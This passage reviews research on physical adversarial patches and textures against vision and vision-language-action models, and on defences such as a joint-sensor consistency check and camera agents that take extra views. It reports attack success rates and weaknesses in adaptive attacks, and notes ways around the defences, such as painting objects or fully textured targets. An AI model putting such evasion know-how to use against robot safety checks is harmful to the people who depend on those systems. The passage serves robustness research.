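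A filter can protect a detector better against some patterns than others. Yang and colleagues put patches on vehicles in CARLA to hide the vehicles from a detector, and measured average precision, a score for finding objects and locating them accurately. One noisy pattern lowered the score from 81.0% to 28.5%, and smoothing noisy areas brought it back to 74.7%. The same filter raised the score only from 38.9% to 51.3% against a camouflage pattern made of flat coloured shapes, so an attacker who knew about the filter would choose the camouflage.

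### Checking the image against the robot's joints

A robot arm has sensors in its joints that a printed patch can't affect. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses these sensors to check the camera's images. It reports that patches that work across many tasks disturb the model's perception of the robot, either by hiding the arm's features or adding false ones elsewhere.

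From the joint positions, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration, the defence calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It then compares the visual features in each image region with typical robot features and typical background features. This gives each region $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, and the weights add up to 1. If $p_k$ is the centre of the region and $M$ is the set of regions where the arm should be, the mismatch is

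$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \min_{j \in M} \lVert p_k - p_j \rVert^2}.$$

If a patch 100 pixels from the arm attracts half of the weight and the rest stays on the arm, then $D = \sqrt{0.5 \times 100^2} \approx 71$ pixels. If $D$ is above a threshold, the defence masks the regions that contribute most to the mismatch until $D$ falls below the threshold or the defence reaches its masking limit.

The researchers tested the defence on OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO. Seven kinds of patch, all optimised on LIBERO-Spatial, had cut the undefended OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less in every suite. They report that the defence detected the attacks, significantly improved task success, and also helped on a real robot arm.

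They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserved the robot's features and one that kept the mismatch low, but both made the patches less effective. This is good evidence that the defence works against patches that disrupt the model's perception of its arm. However, a texture that makes a bowl appear to be somewhere else need not affect how the model perceives the arm, so an attacker who paints objects might avoid detection. Testing the defence on Tex3D's textures would show whether this happens.

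### Agents that look again

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, let the agent move its camera when a pattern might be misleading it. Their system, EAD, has a perception model and a movement policy. At each step, the perception model combines the new view $o_t$ with a summary $b_{t-1}$ of earlier views, producing an answer $\hat y_t$ and a new summary $b_t$. The movement policy uses $b_t$ to decide how far to turn the camera sideways and up or down:

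$$(\hat y_t, b_t) = f(o_t, b_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(b_t).$$

The perception model trains first, learning to combine views from random camera movements. The two models then train together in a differentiable simulator, which can compute how a small camera movement would change the next image and therefore the error in the next answer. The training scenes include patches of random noise but no optimised patches.

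In theory, a policy trained this way chooses the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it maximises

$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t).$$

An agent that assigns a 50% probability to each of two people has an entropy of 1 bit. A view that raises one person's probability to 90% reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits.

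The main test was face recognition on 3D reconstructions of photographs, where the attacker puts patterned glasses on a face to make it pass for someone else. The agent took up to four views of the face. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded as the researchers added parts of the defence. The single-view attack is MIM, and the multi-view attack is 3DAdv, which optimises the pattern over angles of up to 15 degrees.

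| Agent | Single-view pattern | Multi-view pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Random views, simple combination | 4.2% | 76.8% |
| Random views, learned combination | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Learned combination and movement | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| The same, trained with noise patches | 4.1% | 7.2% |

With no defence, the single-view pattern always worked. Moving the camera at random defeated it, but defeating the multi-view pattern required both learned parts of the defence. With the defence, accuracy on unaltered faces rose from 88.9% to 90.5%.

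Wu and colleagues also tried four adaptive attacks on faces. One optimised the glasses over random camera movements, one corrupted the summary of earlier views, one was designed to keep the camera still, and one followed the gradient through all four steps. The first prevented recognition most often, in 22.1% of cases, compared with 13.7% for 3DAdv. The attack designed to keep the camera still had the highest success rate for passing as someone else, at 9.4%.

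These rates are the highest that the researchers' attacks achieved, and a better attack might succeed more often. The attack that followed the whole gradient used the most information about the agent but prevented recognition in only 15.8% of cases, perhaps because gradients become unreliable over several steps. The printed formula for keeping the camera still also has a sign error, so it rewards the attacker for larger movements.

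### Learning to plan several looks

EAD plans one look at a time and sometimes returns to a view it has already seen. Yang and colleagues' version, REIN-EAD, instead learns by trial and error to choose a useful sequence of views, up to 16 for faces. Its reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}(\hat y_{t-1}, y) - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(\hat y_t, y),$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a look that reduces the error earns a reward. This needs no differentiable simulator, which allowed the researchers to train the agent in CARLA. They also trained it on patches optimised in advance against its visual network.

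Wu and colleagues put patterns on billboards in 360 CARLA scenes and measured how well a detector found the objects around them. The attacks lowered the detection score from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%. EAD raised it to just over 39%, recovering roughly half of the loss, and did not change the score when there was no attack.

Yang and colleagues instead put the pattern on the side of a vehicle and let the camera turn up to 60 degrees around it. Four attacks lowered the undefended detector's score from 81.0% to between 28.5% and 38.9%. With the REIN-EAD defence, the score was between 82.0% and 82.9% under attack and 83.2% without an attack.

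Neither study reports an adaptive attack in CARLA, so the near-complete recovery in the second test may not hold against one. The agent had also trained on all 41 vehicle models in the test, though in other locations. The camera could move freely around a vehicle, which a car in traffic can't do.

The adaptive attack succeeded 29.0% of the time on the scanned objects, but the attacker optimised it over random camera movements rather than the ones REIN-EAD would choose. For faces, the results table gives no figure for the attack through the whole sequence of views. The adaptive attack that optimised over random movements succeeded in 4.2% of attempts to pass as someone else, compared with 7.4% for ordinary 3DAdv. An attacker who knows more about the defence should do at least as well, so the adaptive attack was probably weaker than it could have been.

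### Why still images cannot score this defence

The agent's main defence is to take more views of the scene, which it can't do with still images. If it is tested on the first view alone, it may be fooled by a pattern that wouldn't fool it after a few more views.

Showing the agent a recorded series of views would test how well it combines views, but not how well it chooses them. In the face experiment, the multi-view pattern succeeded 30.8% of the time when the views were random and 11.3% when the agent chose them, so a recording made by a randomly moving camera would have overstated the risk almost threefold. Photographs could replace the simulator only in a closed-loop test, where they covered every angle the agent might choose and the agent's choice determined which photograph came next.

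Even the closed-loop tests of EAD and REIN-EAD end with a label or a box around an object. They don't show whether a robot would act safely on that output, or what it should do while it is still looking.

### Patterns that mislead from every side

Looking again helps only if some reachable view gives the right evidence. Suppose the agent treats its views as independent and compares the correct answer $y$ with the attacker's answer $y_{adv}$. After $n$ views, the balance of evidence is

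$$\log\frac{P(y \mid o_1,\ldots,o_n)}{P(y_{adv} \mid o_1,\ldots,o_n)} = \log\frac{P(y)}{P(y_{adv})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(o_i \mid y)}{P(o_i \mid y_{adv})}.$$

Suppose an agent's score starts at 0, meaning both answers are equally likely, and each misleading view adds −1 while each clean view adds +2. An agent that sees a patched object from two misleading angles and two clean ones ends at +2 and answers correctly. An agent misled by a texture from all four angles ends at −4. Four more misleading views would take its score to −8, making it more certain of the wrong answer.

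The multi-view glasses also fooled the randomly moving agent in 76.8% of cases. An attack can also work by hiding the important part of an object. When a patch covered the face of a green doll, REIN-EAD kept calling the doll broccoli, however many views it took.

In the main tests, the patterns covered about 8% of a face image, 20% of an object's outline or 25% of a vehicle's, leaving the rest of the target clean. Yang and colleagues limited the camera's angles for faces so that the agent could not defeat the attack just by turning until the patch was out of view. But neither study covered a whole object with an adversarial texture.

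A stronger test would optimise such a texture on the views the defended agent chooses, then run the agent again and repeat, much as TRACO refreshes its targets after each rollout. The agent might learn to look at the object's shape or surroundings instead of its surface.
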